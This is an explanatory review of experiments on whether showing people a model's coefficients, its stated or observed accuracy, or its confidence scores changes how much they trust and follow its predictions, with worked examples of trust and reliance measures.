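# How showing a model's internals, accuracy or confidence affects people's trust in AI: the experimental findings

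## What the experiments disclose and how they measure trust

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) means the information a user receives about an AI system, such as how it reaches an answer or how often its answers are right. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) notes that European data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" when algorithms make decisions. Many researchers have also expected people to be more willing to trust a model they understand. This raises the questions of whether people trust an AI more when they learn more about it, and whether it matters what they learn.

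In online experiments, researchers randomly divide participants into groups, give the groups the same AI predictions, and vary what each group learns about the AI. The early experiments, published between 2018 and 2022, used small statistical models that predicted a price or a yes-or-no outcome. Researchers have since turned to language models, the systems behind chatbots, but many of the designs and measures they use come from those years.

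### The forms of disclosure

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York City with help from a model. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results. The coefficient for bathrooms, for example, was $350,000. Some participants had a clear model and could see its internals, which were these coefficients. Others had a black-box model and saw only the apartment's features and the predicted price.

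Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues use "transparency" only to mean that a model's internals are visible. Other researchers use it more broadly, so readers need to check what participants saw when they read that "transparency" did or did not raise trust.

Accuracy describes a model's results, so a person can know it without knowing how the model works. It is simplest to define for a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether an apartment will sell for more than $1 million. Stated accuracy is a figure that the participant reads before starting, for example that the model was correct for 90% of apartments in earlier tests. Observed accuracy is the model's score on the participant's own tasks, which the participant learns through feedback, for example that the model was correct for 11 of 20 apartments.

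Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, studied both stated and observed accuracy, using a model that predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their date again. Participants read the stated accuracy in the instructions and again beside each prediction. After twenty tasks, a feedback screen showed them the model's score so far next to their own. Stated and observed accuracy can easily differ, because the cases used to measure the stated accuracy may not resemble the new ones and because twenty tasks are a small sample. A model that is right 80% of the time in the long run will average 16 correct answers out of 20, but 14 or 18 would not be unusual.

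A confidence score is the model's own estimate of the probability that one prediction is correct. A model might predict a price above $1 million for two apartments, with a score of 95% for one and 55% for the other. On a yes-or-no question the score runs from 50% to 100%, because the model predicts the answer with the higher estimated probability. Experiments present the score in different ways. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, displayed it as a number between 0 and 1 and spelled out the percentage. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, told participants how many times out of ten the model was correct on similar cases, because earlier work had found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities.

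A confidence score applies to a single prediction, while accuracy and internals describe the whole model. Someone who knows only that a model is right 90% of the time has no reason to trust it more on one apartment than on another, but confidence scores of 95% for one and 55% for the other would provide a reason. The model's coefficients are also the same for every apartment, though in principle an attentive reader can use them to spot a case where the formula will fail. For example, the formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom without accounting for unusual layouts, so its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is too high.

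A prediction explanation, which is an account of why a model made one particular prediction, is different from the model's internals. In a linear regression, it is easy to get from the internals to an explanation. Multiplying the bathroom coefficient by two shows that two bathrooms account for $700,000 of this apartment's predicted price. A neural network has far too many internal numbers for anyone to do this by eye, so researchers compute an explanation after the prediction is made. Zhang and colleagues used the Shapley method, which assigns each attribute a share of the prediction, to explain a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They drew the shares as bars, with orange for attributes that pointed to a higher income and blue for those that pointed to a lower one. Part of the appeal was that a chart where no bar stood out might indicate a doubtful prediction,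 in which case the explanation could partly serve as a confidence score.

Explanations can also mislead. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that a correct prediction can come with an incorrect explanation, and an incorrect prediction with a correct one.

### A typical trial

Participants sign up online, and a computer assigns them to groups at random. The groups therefore differ only by chance in age, skill or attitude to technology, and if trust differs by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the disclosure. Participants read the instructions, sometimes answer a question to show they understood them, and often practise before the main task. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave participants ten practice apartments and revealed the actual price after each.

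In each task, the participant looks at the apartment's features and enters an answer. The screen then shows the model's answer and, depending on the group, the coefficients, the stated accuracy, the confidence score or nothing more. The participant gives a final answer, which may repeat the first, match the model's or, if it is a number, fall between the two. Feedback, if there is any, comes last. Zhang and colleagues gave it after every task, while Yin and colleagues waited until the halfway point so that they could compare trust before and after participants learned the model's observed accuracy.

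Most experiments ask participants for their own answer before showing them the model's, so that researchers can see whether they change their minds. Raees and Papangelis found this order in 20 of their 22 experiments. Four showed the model's answer from the outset, in some cases alongside the usual order. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) collects three answers in each trial, one before the participant sees the AI's prediction, one after the prediction, and one after an explanation, so that the effect of the explanation can be separated from that of the prediction. Participants had read that the AI was right about 76% of the time. They answered correctly in 49.8% of cases after seeing its prediction and in 48.8% after also seeing the explanation.

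Zhang and colleagues' first experiment is one of a few that depart from this pattern. Half of its groups never saw the model's prediction, so they had to decide whether to hand the case over to the model without knowing its answer, which is a stricter test of trust. Zhang and colleagues also paid participants 5 cents for each correct final answer and deducted 2 cents for each wrong one, to give them a reason to choose carefully.

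Researchers try to give every group the same predictions. If the group with the clear model also received better predictions, its members might follow the model more often because it was right more often, and researchers could not tell how much seeing the coefficients had contributed. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared a two-feature model with an eight-feature one. They gave both models the same coefficients for bathrooms and floor area, rounded every prediction to the nearest $100,000, and chose ordinary apartments for which the rounded predictions agreed. Yin and colleagues wanted to state accuracies of 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% without deceiving anyone, so they built four models that achieved those scores on 500 other speed daters and made the same predictions for the forty events in the experiment.

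Observed accuracy is harder to vary between groups, because groups that see the same predictions for the same tasks also see the same accuracy. In a later experiment, Yin and colleagues therefore let the predictions differ in the first half, where the model was right 55%, 80% or 100% of the time. They then compared trust in the second half, where every group saw the same predictions.

Most participants come from crowdsourcing platforms, websites where people do small tasks for pay. All four founding experiments described so far recruited from Amazon Mechanical Turk. It opened in 2005 and offered surveys and research studies alongside jobs such as transcription and data labeling, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, a study of six such platforms, calls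 it the first that researchers used widely to recruit participants, but adds that Amazon did little to screen the site's workers. The site closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its notice *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). One alternative, Prolific, advertises more than 200,000 vetted participants, a minimum reward, and filters for selecting participants (*Don't let participant recruitment slow your research down*).

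Such platforms make large samples affordable. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited 1,250 people for their first experiment, and Yin and colleagues recruited 1,994 for theirs. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged about 309. Because researchers rely on these platforms, nearly all the evidence comes from laypeople doing tasks outside their jobs.

### Measures of trust

Trust has no direct gauge, so researchers either record what people do or ask them how they feel. For yes-or-no tasks, Yin and colleagues defined two measures of behavior that many later experiments have adopted:

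agreement fraction = tasks on which the final answer matches the model's ÷ all tasks

switch fraction = tasks on which the participant first disagreed with the model and then changed to its answer ÷ all tasks on which the participant first disagreed

Suppose a participant completes 20 tasks. On 12, the participant's first answer matches the model's and doesn't change. On 3 of the other 8, the participant switches to the model's answer. The agreement fraction is (12 + 3) ÷ 20 = 0.75, and the switch fraction is 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375.

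A participant who agrees with the model on 15 tasks from the start and never changes an answer also has an agreement fraction of 0.75, but a switch fraction of 0 ÷ 5 = 0, because the model had no effect on their answers. Zhang and colleagues regard switching as the stricter measure because it counts only cases where the participant had to act on the model's answer. But it rests on fewer tasks, so with 8 disagreements, a single change of mind moves the switch fraction by 0.125.

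Numerical answers call for other measures, because a person can go part of the way. Let *m* be the model's prediction, *u₁* the participant's first estimate and *u₂* the final one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used these two:

deviation = |*m* − *u₂*|

weight of advice = |*u₂* − *u₁*| ÷ |*m* − *u₁*|

Deviation is the difference between the participant's final answer and the model's, so a smaller deviation means the participant followed the model more closely. Weight of advice is how far the participant moved from their initial answer toward the model's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. It is 0 for someone who keeps their initial answer and 1 for someone who adopts the model's.

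Suppose a participant first estimates $900,000, the model predicts $1.2 million, and the participant settles on $1.05 million. The final estimate deviates from the model's prediction by $150,000. The participant moved $150,000 of a possible $300,000, which gives a weight of advice of 0.5. Another participant who started at $1.05 million and kept that estimate would have the same deviation but a weight of advice of 0.

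Weight of advice is undefined if the first estimate equals the model's, because the denominator is then zero. The formula ignores direction, so someone who responds to the model by lowering their estimate from $900,000 to $750,000 also scores 0.5, even though they moved away from the advice. It also requires a first estimate that the disclosure has not influenced. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ensured this by collecting first estimates for all twelve test apartments before telling participants that there was a model.

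They also recorded two kinds of error. Simulation error is the gap between the model's prediction and the participant's guess at that prediction, and it measures how well people understand the model. Prediction error is the gap between the participant's estimate and the actual selling price. Both are easy to mistake for measures of trust, but a person can understand a model perfectly and still ignore it, or follow it closely and be badly wrong.

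Self-reported trust comes from a survey question. At the end of the session, Yin and colleagues asked participants to rate how much they had trusted the model's predictions in each half, from 1 ("I didn't trust it at all") to 10 ("I fully trust it"). Rechkemmer and Yin asked the same kind of question, and after every task they also asked participants to rate, from 0 to 1, how likely the model's prediction was to be correct. They call the average of these likelihood ratings the participant's belief in the model's accuracy.

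Asking people whether they trust an AI and observing whether they rely on it measure different things. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes trust as a psychological state and reliance as behavior, and notes that people may rely on a system for reasons other than trust, such as saving time. The two measures sometimes disagree, so a claim that a disclosure "increased trust" is incomplete without the measure used.

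### Why more trust is not always better

All of these measures record the level of trust, meaning how much or how often people follow the model, but not whether following it was a good idea. For example, the participant who disagreed with the model on 8 tasks and switched on 3 has an agreement fraction of 0.75 and a switch fraction of 0.375, regardless of which answers were correct. Suppose the model was right on 5 of those 8 tasks and wrong on 3. If all three switches were on tasks where the model was right, the participant would get 6 of the 8 correct, three by switching and three by keeping their original answers where the model was wrong. If all three were on tasks where the model was wrong, the participant would get none of the 8 correct.

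Trust calibration means following the AI more when it is likely to be right and less when it is likely to be wrong. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from raising trust. A disclosure that makes people follow a model more on every task will improve their results if the model is much better than they are, but it won't help them tell good predictions from bad ones.

People should sometimes overrule even an accurate model. The 2021 version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* cites a standard example from research on decisions. A model may predict very well who goes to the movies each week, but people should disregard its prediction for someone who has just broken a leg.

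Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Ibrahim and colleagues treat over-reliance as a behavior rather than an attitude, so a person who says they deeply distrust the AI but accepts its wrong answer has still over-relied.

A participant's final answer can match a wrong prediction even when the model did not cause the error, because the participant may have made the same mistake independently. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that exclude such cases, and Raees and Papangelis found at least one of them in 10 of the 22 experiments in their review. Relative AI reliance is the share of tasks on which the participant switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the participant was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share on which the participant kept their answer, out of those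 where the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong. The participant with 6 correct answers out of 8 scores 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 on relative AI reliance and 3 ÷ 3 = 1 on relative self-reliance, while the participant with no correct answers scores 0 on both.

In real use, people don't know in advance which predictions are wrong, so they need some sign of which ones to doubt. A confidence score can be that sign if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the predictions are right. Out of 100 predictions with a score of 80%, about 80 should be correct. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident, and people who trust its scores will follow it too often. Rechkemmer and Yin note that unadjusted scores from machine-learning models are often poorly calibrated.

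Confidence scores can help people decide which predictions to follow. Suppose a model makes 50 predictions with a score of 90%, of which 45 are right, and 50 with a score of 60%, of which 30 are right. Its overall accuracy is 75%. A person who is right 70% of the time on both sets would get 70 answers right alone and 75 by always following the model. They would get 80 (45 + 35) by following the model on the 90% predictions and using their own judgment on the rest. They could not have separated the two sets if they had known only the model's overall accuracy. Even calibrated scores don't always make this possible, because a model that gave all 100 predictions a score of 75% would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help anyone choose between them.

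To measure trust calibration in behavior, Zhang and colleagues divided the model's confidence range, from 50% to 100%, into five equal bands, showed each participant eight cases from each band, and computed the switch fraction for each band. People whose trust is well calibrated switch rarely in the lowest band and often in the highest.

Good trust calibration still does not guarantee better decisions. In the example above, the person gained because they were right 70% of the time on cases where the model was right only 60% of the time. If they had also been right on only 60% of those cases, following the model selectively would have given 45 + 30 = 75 correct answers, the same as always following it. Zhang and colleagues suspected something similar in their experiment, where the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for the participants.

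## Experiments that show or hide a model's internals

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, to test whether seeing a model's internals changes how people use it. They described three in a 2018 preprint and published all four in 2021. They preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting data so that they could not later present a chance result as one they had predicted.

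The researchers expected people to find a simple, clear model easier to predict than a complex black box and to follow it more closely. They also suspected that visible internals would help people catch the model's mistakes, but they left the direction of that hypothesis open because people who understand a model might follow it more closely even when it is wrong.

### The first apartment experiment

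The 1,250 participants in the first experiment were divided into five groups of about 250 and estimated apartment prices. Four groups had a model, which was either clear or a black box and used either two features or eight. This 2×2 design lets researchers estimate the effect of seeing the internals separately from the effect of the number of features. The fifth group had no model.

The two-feature model used this formula:

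price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The eight-feature model added bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. All participants saw all eight features of each apartment, even if their model used only two. Before starting, participants with a model had to answer a question about how many features it used.

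The two models shared these three numbers, but their predictions differed slightly. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, the smaller model predicted $1,015,000 and the larger one $957,560. After rounding, every group saw a prediction of $1 million.

Every participant who was given a model first saw its predictions for ten practice apartments alongside the real prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose apartments on which the model's errors were typical. Its predictions ranged from about $500,000 too low to $300,000 too high and were off by about $180,000 on average. Even the black-box groups therefore knew a good deal about how well the model performed. The experiment measures the effect of showing coefficients to people who already have that experience, which may be smaller than the effect on people without it.

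In the test, participants first guessed what the model would predict for each apartment. They then saw the prediction, rated how confident they were that it was right, and gave their own estimate of the price. These were the group averages:

| Group | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance between own estimate and model's prediction | Error in own estimate | Own estimate for the three-bathroom apartment |
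|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 | $1.48 million |
| Clear, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 | $1.38 million |
| Black box, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 | $1.36 million |
| Black box, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 | $1.25 million |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 | – |

The first three columns of figures cover ten ordinary apartments. Seeing the internals helped people predict the model's output only when the formula was short. People who saw all eight coefficients predicted it less accurately than any other group, perhaps because eight multiplications are hard to do in one's head.

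Being able to predict the model did not lead people to follow it more closely. In the preregistered comparison, people's estimates differed from the model's prediction by an average of $155,000 with the clear two-feature model and $151,000 with the black-box eight-feature model. If the two models had the same effect, a gap at least this large would occur about half the time (p = 0.5).

That comparison changes both whether the internals are shown and the number of features. Comparing both clear groups with both black-box groups isolates the effect of showing the internals. In this comparison, people with a clear model followed it slightly less, by about $12,000 (p = 0.016), or 1% of the average selling price of $1.2 million. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose their sample size to detect differences of $50,000 or more in the preregistered comparison, so a large effect on following is unlikely,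 but they could have missed a small one.

Most participants would have been more accurate if they had followed the model more closely. Those who had a model missed the real price by $232,000 to $248,000 on average, compared with $331,000 for people working alone and $180,000 for the model itself.

People's stated opinions of the model differed slightly more than their behavior did. On a five-point scale, those with the clear two-feature model were 0.25 points more confident in its predictions than those with the black-box eight-feature model. This was a difference of 0.23 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), and researchers usually regard 0.2 as small.

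To find out whether people would catch a serious mistake, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ended the test with two apartments that the model overpriced. One was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model predicted a price of $1.5 million, of which the bathrooms contributed $1.05 million. The apartment had no real price, but it was clearly not worth that much. Whether the model used two features or eight, people who saw its internals gave estimates over $100,000 closer to the mistaken prediction than people who did not (p = 0.003 for the overall effect of showing the internals).

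The other apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the models predicted $1.1 million or more. Compared with the black-box groups, the clear groups did not stay significantly closer to the model's prediction, but their estimates were further from the real price. People with no model gave estimates closer to the real price than people with one.

### Three follow-up experiments

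Participants may have missed the model's overpricing because every price on the Upper West Side seemed too high to them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 750 new people and divided the prices by ten, which brought them close to the US median. The main results were the same. Participants who saw the clear two-feature model guessed its predictions to within $12,000 on average, compared with $20,000 to $26,000 in the other groups, but they did not follow its predictions significantly more closely. For the three-bathroom apartment, which the model now overpriced at about $150,000, the clear groups estimated $146,000 and $136,000, and the black-box groups $132,000 and $122,000. This time the researchers had predicted that people shown a clear model would correct its overpricing less.

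The small rise in confidence did not replicate. Cohen's *d* fell to 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size.

The next experiment, with 1,000 people, measured weight of advice. Participants made all their first estimates before seeing the model. In a smaller trial, they had taken the apartments one at a time, and those with the clear two-feature model soon began to make first estimates that resembled its predictions, before seeing the prediction for that apartment. They seemed to have learned the coefficients from earlier apartments and applied them to the next.

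In the main experiment, weight of advice averaged 0.64 for the clear two-feature model and 0.60 for the black-box eight-feature model, not a significant difference (p = 0.2). In the other two groups, it averaged 0.64 for the clear model and 0.55 for the black box. Across all four groups, however, people gave clear models slightly more weight (p = 0.001). The small effect in the first New York experiment was in the opposite direction.

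This time, participants practiced on three apartments without the model, so none of them had seen its predictions next to real prices. Seeing the coefficients may influence people a little more when they have no track record to judge the model by, although the experiment did not test this. Another group saw the black-box predictions labeled "Human Expert" and gave them about the same weight, 0.61.

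In this experiment, people with a clear model corrected the high predictions for both unusual apartments about as well as people with a black box did, so the earlier harm to error correction did not recur.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their last experiment to find out why. They gave 800 people a two-feature model, either clear or black-box, and no longer asked them to guess its predictions. Half of the participants saw a message that marked unusual apartments as possible outliers. Among those who didn't see it, the average estimate for the three-bathroom apartment was $1.43 million with a clear model and $1.32 million with a black box. Among those who did, both groups averaged $1.27 million. Results were similar for a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The clear and black-box groups differed by $110,000 without the message and $50,000 with it,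 and the smaller difference could be due to chance (p = 0.1).

### Information overload and anchoring

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two reasons why people with a clear model were worse at correcting its mistake. The first is information overload, in which the coefficients and sums fill the screen and people overlook the odd combination of features. The second is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their own estimates while their guess at the model's prediction was still on the screen. People with the clear two-feature model had guessed its prediction well, so the number they saw was too high. People with a black box wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower and saw a lower number.

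The weight-of-advice experiment is consistent with both ideas. Participants had already looked at each apartment without coefficients to distract them, and the number on the screen was their own first estimate. But because the design removed both possible causes at once, the result does not show which one mattered.

In the outlier experiment, nobody guessed the model's prediction, so no guess could act as an anchor. Yet without a warning, people with a clear model still stayed $110,000 closer to the mistaken price. The gap had been $120,000 in the first experiment, with the same apartment and the two-feature model. The guess on the screen therefore seems to have contributed little.

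Information overload explains more of the results, but not all of them. In the first two experiments, people who saw only two coefficients were worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment than people who saw eight. If people overlook more as the screen fills up, the group that saw eight should have been the worst. The results for ordinary apartments fit better, because that group was the worst at guessing the model's predictions, followed them least and made the largest errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this pattern only when they reexamined the data, and they mention another possible reason for it: the coefficient for total rooms was negative, which may have looked like a mistake and made people doubt the model.

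The warning's success is not strong evidence of overload either, because being told that an apartment is unusual gives people a reason to doubt any model's price for it. The warning also lowered the estimates of people given a black-box model, from $1.32 million to $1.27 million.

Another possibility is that people believed the coefficients. Someone who reads that a bathroom is worth $350,000 may find $1.5 million reasonable for an apartment with three of them. The smaller trial gives this some support, because people in it began to price apartments the way the model did. Belief in the coefficients would also explain why the harm disappeared when people had first formed their own view of the apartment or had read that it was an outlier. The experiments recorded estimates and ratings, but not where people looked or how they reasoned, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

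### "Trust" in 2018 and "following" in 2021

In the abstract of their 2018 preprint, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report "no difference in multiple measures of trust". The measures were weight of advice and the distance between a participant's estimate and the model's prediction. They label the hypothesis about distance "Trust" and treat a smaller distance as higher trust.

The 2021 version uses the same formula but calls the hypothesis "Deviation". In its abstract, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues write only that they did not find that people followed the clear model's predictions more closely. This wording is more accurate, because a person can end up close to a prediction without trusting the model. The confidence rating is the only question in these experiments that resembles self-reported trust, and it rose slightly in the first experiment.

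The conclusion about mistakes became stronger in the same period. According to the 2018 abstract, clear models "did not improve" people's ability to correct mistakes; according to the 2021 abstract, they made it worse, "seemingly due to information overload". By 2021, the outlier experiment, which is not in the preprint, had confirmed the harm. Seeing a linear model's coefficients did not consistently change how closely people followed it. This is a more exact summary of the work than "transparency does not increase trust", which follows the older wording.

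### Understanding without more trust

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, asked people directly about trust. Their 199 participants studied an algorithm that decided on applications to a master's program. This linear model weighed fifteen attributes of each applicant, such as test scores, and gave one of four answers from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

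Four groups each used a different interface to explore the algorithm. Two interfaces included a bar that showed how the weighted attributes added up to the decision, and the other two showed only the attributes and the decision. One interface of each kind was interactive, so participants could change an applicant's attributes and see whether the decision changed. A fifth group saw only a list of the attributes. Because the bar showed what each attribute contributed for a particular applicant, it was a prediction explanation as well as a view of the internals.

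Participants then answered twelve questions about the algorithm, for instance whether a higher verbal or a higher quantitative test score would help an applicant more. Cheng and colleagues hid the names of three attributes so that people could not answer every question from general knowledge. The group with only the list answered 4.6 questions correctly. The other groups' scores were higher by these amounts:

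| Interface | Without the bar | With the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.6 (not significant) | 1.3 |
| Interactive | 2.3 | 2.9 |

Cheng and colleagues estimate that showing the algorithm's workings led to about one more correct answer, though the differences within each row are a little smaller. People who saw the bar did not feel they understood the algorithm better. The researchers suggest that the bar may have made them aware of how complicated the algorithm was.

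Trust did not change significantly in any group. On a seven-point scale, the group with the list averaged 4.5, and the others were at most 0.24 points higher. With about 40 people in each group, these differences have a margin of error of about half a point, so the experiment could have missed a modest increase.

Participants' comments suggest why understanding the algorithm made so little difference to their trust. Some disliked the idea of a machine making such a decision, however it worked. Others thought an algorithm could not recognize exceptional cases, or wanted to argue their case to a person. Seeing a bar chart would not resolve these objections. Some also distrusted the algorithm because of the hidden attributes, and this may have lowered trust in every group.

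A more recent experiment on loan approvals, *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), found much higher self-reported trust with an interactive explanation (an average rating of 4.22) than without an explanation (2.98). It tested explanations of decisions rather than a view of the whole model, and it measured ratings, which can rise without any change in what people do.

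### Newer tests with other models

The clearest recent test of visible internals uses a more flexible model than linear regression. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a rental service would lend out in a given hour. They used a generalized additive model, which replaces each coefficient with a curve:

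predicted rentals = constant + *f₁*(temperature) + *f₂*(humidity) + … + *f₆*(time of day)

A curve can show, for example, that warmth increases rentals only up to a point. People can still read the model one feature at a time, because it only adds up the values from the six curves.

Everyone read that the model was off by 80 bicycles on average, and about half also saw the curves. Before making twenty predictions, most participants had to decide whether to use the model for all of them, with up to £5 at stake depending on their accuracy. Of those who had seen the curves, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who had not (p = 0.72). This matches the apartment experiments, but it is weak evidence that showing internals has no effect. With 180 people choosing, the data are compatible with anything from a drop in model use of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 18.

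People who had seen the curves also made slightly smaller errors, averaging 109 bicycles compared with 116 for those who hadn't (p = 0.09). Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect of this size reliably. They point out that participants saw the curves only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and may not have studied them.

Letting people adjust the model's predictions had a much larger effect. When participants could change them by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose to use the model, compared with 51.1% of those who had to accept its predictions unchanged. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a 2018 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, had found the same effect with a model whose internals participants did not see.

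Other work suggests that some facts about a model's workings are more useful than others. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025) studied people who knew something relevant that the algorithm did not. When predicting product demand, people tended to average their own estimate with the algorithm's instead of adjusting its prediction for what they alone knew. "Feature transparency" helped them judge how to depart from the algorithm's predictions and reduced their errors by 25%, even though the algorithm remained a black box.

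This is consistent with the apartment results. In those experiments, every group with a model, including the black-box groups, had to know how many features it used, so the experiments tested the effect of also showing the coefficients. Knowing which facts a model ignores gives a person a reason to correct it in particular cases, but knowing the size of its bathroom coefficient helps only someone who can tell that the size is wrong.

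Seeing a model's internals can also make people less willing to accept its advice. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) studied this effect in a workplace. According to MIT Sloan, employees accepted fewer recommendations when they could look at how the model worked, possibly because they overestimated how well they understood it. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, an experiment with an interactive prediction task, found no robust improvement in trust from interpretability. Showing a model's internals has thus made people slightly more likely to follow it, slightly less likely, or had no detectable effect, depending on the task and the people.

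### Limits of the design

Every group in the apartment experiments saw the same predictions, but an organization that chooses a clear model over a black box often gets different predictions too. Complex models usually outperform simple ones in image recognition and language processing, for example. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues left those complex models out because otherwise they could not have told whether people were responding to the visible internals or to the better predictions.

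The results for the black-box groups may still apply to complex systems, since participants had no reason to think the hidden model was a simple formula. The results for the clear groups are harder to extend, because nobody can show a layperson the internals of a neural network as a short list of coefficients.

The evidence about mistakes is also narrow. All the apartments the model overpriced had too many bathrooms for their size, and the participants were laypeople in a single short session. An estate agent might have seen at once that $350,000 was too much for a third bathroom in a small apartment. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the experiments, they themselves saw from the model's coefficients that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they invented the three-bathroom apartment to exploit that.

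## Experiments that state or reveal a model's accuracy

Stating a model's accuracy has a clearer effect on trust than showing its internals, at least when the stated accuracy is high. In 2019, Yin and colleagues measured the effect of stated accuracy in three preregistered experiments, where 3,793 people in total predicted whether speed daters would want to see their date again. They tested whether people follow a model more when told it is accurate, and whether the stated figure still matters after people have seen the model's results for themselves.

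### Stated accuracy before and after feedback

Each of the 1,994 participants in the first experiment read that the model was right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time, or read nothing about its accuracy. Some in each group earned a flat $1.50. The others earned the same $1.50 plus a bonus of 10 cents for each correct final answer, up to $4 for all forty events.

All four stated accuracy figures were true, because they came from four models that differed in accuracy on the test data but gave the same answers for the forty events in the experiment. Those answers were right for 32 events (80%), so the two models with the highest stated accuracy did worse on these events than on the test data, and the other two did better.

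The feedback screen after the first twenty events always showed that the model had scored 16 out of 20. A computer chose at random which twenty events came first, so a difference between the two halves would not simply mean that one set was harder.

Stated accuracy affected all three measures of trust in both halves, but much less after the feedback:

| Measure | Effect of stated accuracy before feedback (η²) | After feedback (η²) |
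|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Agreement fraction | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Self-reported trust | 0.049 | 0.008 |

Participants differed in how often they switched to the model's answer when they disagreed with it. Stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of this variation before feedback and 1.4% afterwards. This share is the effect size η² (eta squared), and by a common rule of thumb 6% is a medium effect and 1% a small one. The figures for self-reported trust need some caution because participants rated their trust for both halves at the end, when they already knew how the model had scored.

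He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that before feedback, only high stated accuracies made people follow the model more. People told it was 90% or 95% accurate agreed with it on about 80% of tasks, compared with about 75% for people told no figure. People told it was 60% or 70% accurate followed it about as often as those told no figure. Even people told it was 95% accurate therefore gave a different answer from the model's on about one task in five.

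After feedback, the agreement fraction no longer differed significantly between any two groups. The switch fraction still differed for a few pairs, mostly when one group had read a stated accuracy of 60% and the other 90% or 95%. The 70% group no longer differed significantly from the 90% or 95% groups.

The bonus made no detectable difference to any measure in either half. This suggests that people had not ignored the accuracy figure just because they had nothing to gain from using it. But ten cents is a small stake, and Yin and colleagues caution that the result may not apply to a doctor making a life-or-death decision.

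### Models that do better or worse than stated

The model in the first experiment always scored 80%. To test other scores, Yin and colleagues recruited 757 new people for a second experiment with two parts. In one part, the model was right on 55% of the events, and in the other it was right on all of them. In each part, some participants read that the model's accuracy was 60% and others read that it was 90%.

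Before feedback, people who read that the model was 90% accurate followed it more in both parts than people who read that it was 60% accurate. The 90% group still followed it more after learning that it had been right every time (p < 0.001 for both behavioral measures). There was no detectable difference between the groups after they learned that it had been right 55% of the time (p ≈ 0.5 for both).

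The two parts used different speed-dating events, so this experiment could not show whether people follow a model more after seeing it do well. Yin and colleagues tested this in their third experiment, in which they told 1,042 people that the model's accuracy was either 50% or 90% and showed them a first-half score of 55%, 80% or 100%. In the second half, where the predictions were the same for everyone, people followed the model more if it had scored higher in the first, whichever accuracy they had been told. The effect was clearest for switching, with p-values below one in a hundred million. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) also reports that a model's accuracy influenced trust more than the quality of its explanations did.

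The second and third experiments seem to conflict about a model that scores 55%. After people had seen this score, the stated accuracy had no detectable effect in the second experiment but did in the third. Yin and colleagues suspect this is because the stated figures were 30 percentage points apart in the second experiment (60% and 90%) and 40 in the third (50% and 90%), and the wider gap could make a small effect easier to detect. If so, the second experiment shows that the effect is small after a poor score, but not that it is zero.

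The experiments also differed in how accurate the model was. In the second half of the second experiment, it was again right on only 55% of the events, while in the third experiment it was right on 80%. Participants did not learn which predictions were correct, but they may have found the more accurate ones more believable. The data cannot separate this possibility from Yin and colleagues' explanation.

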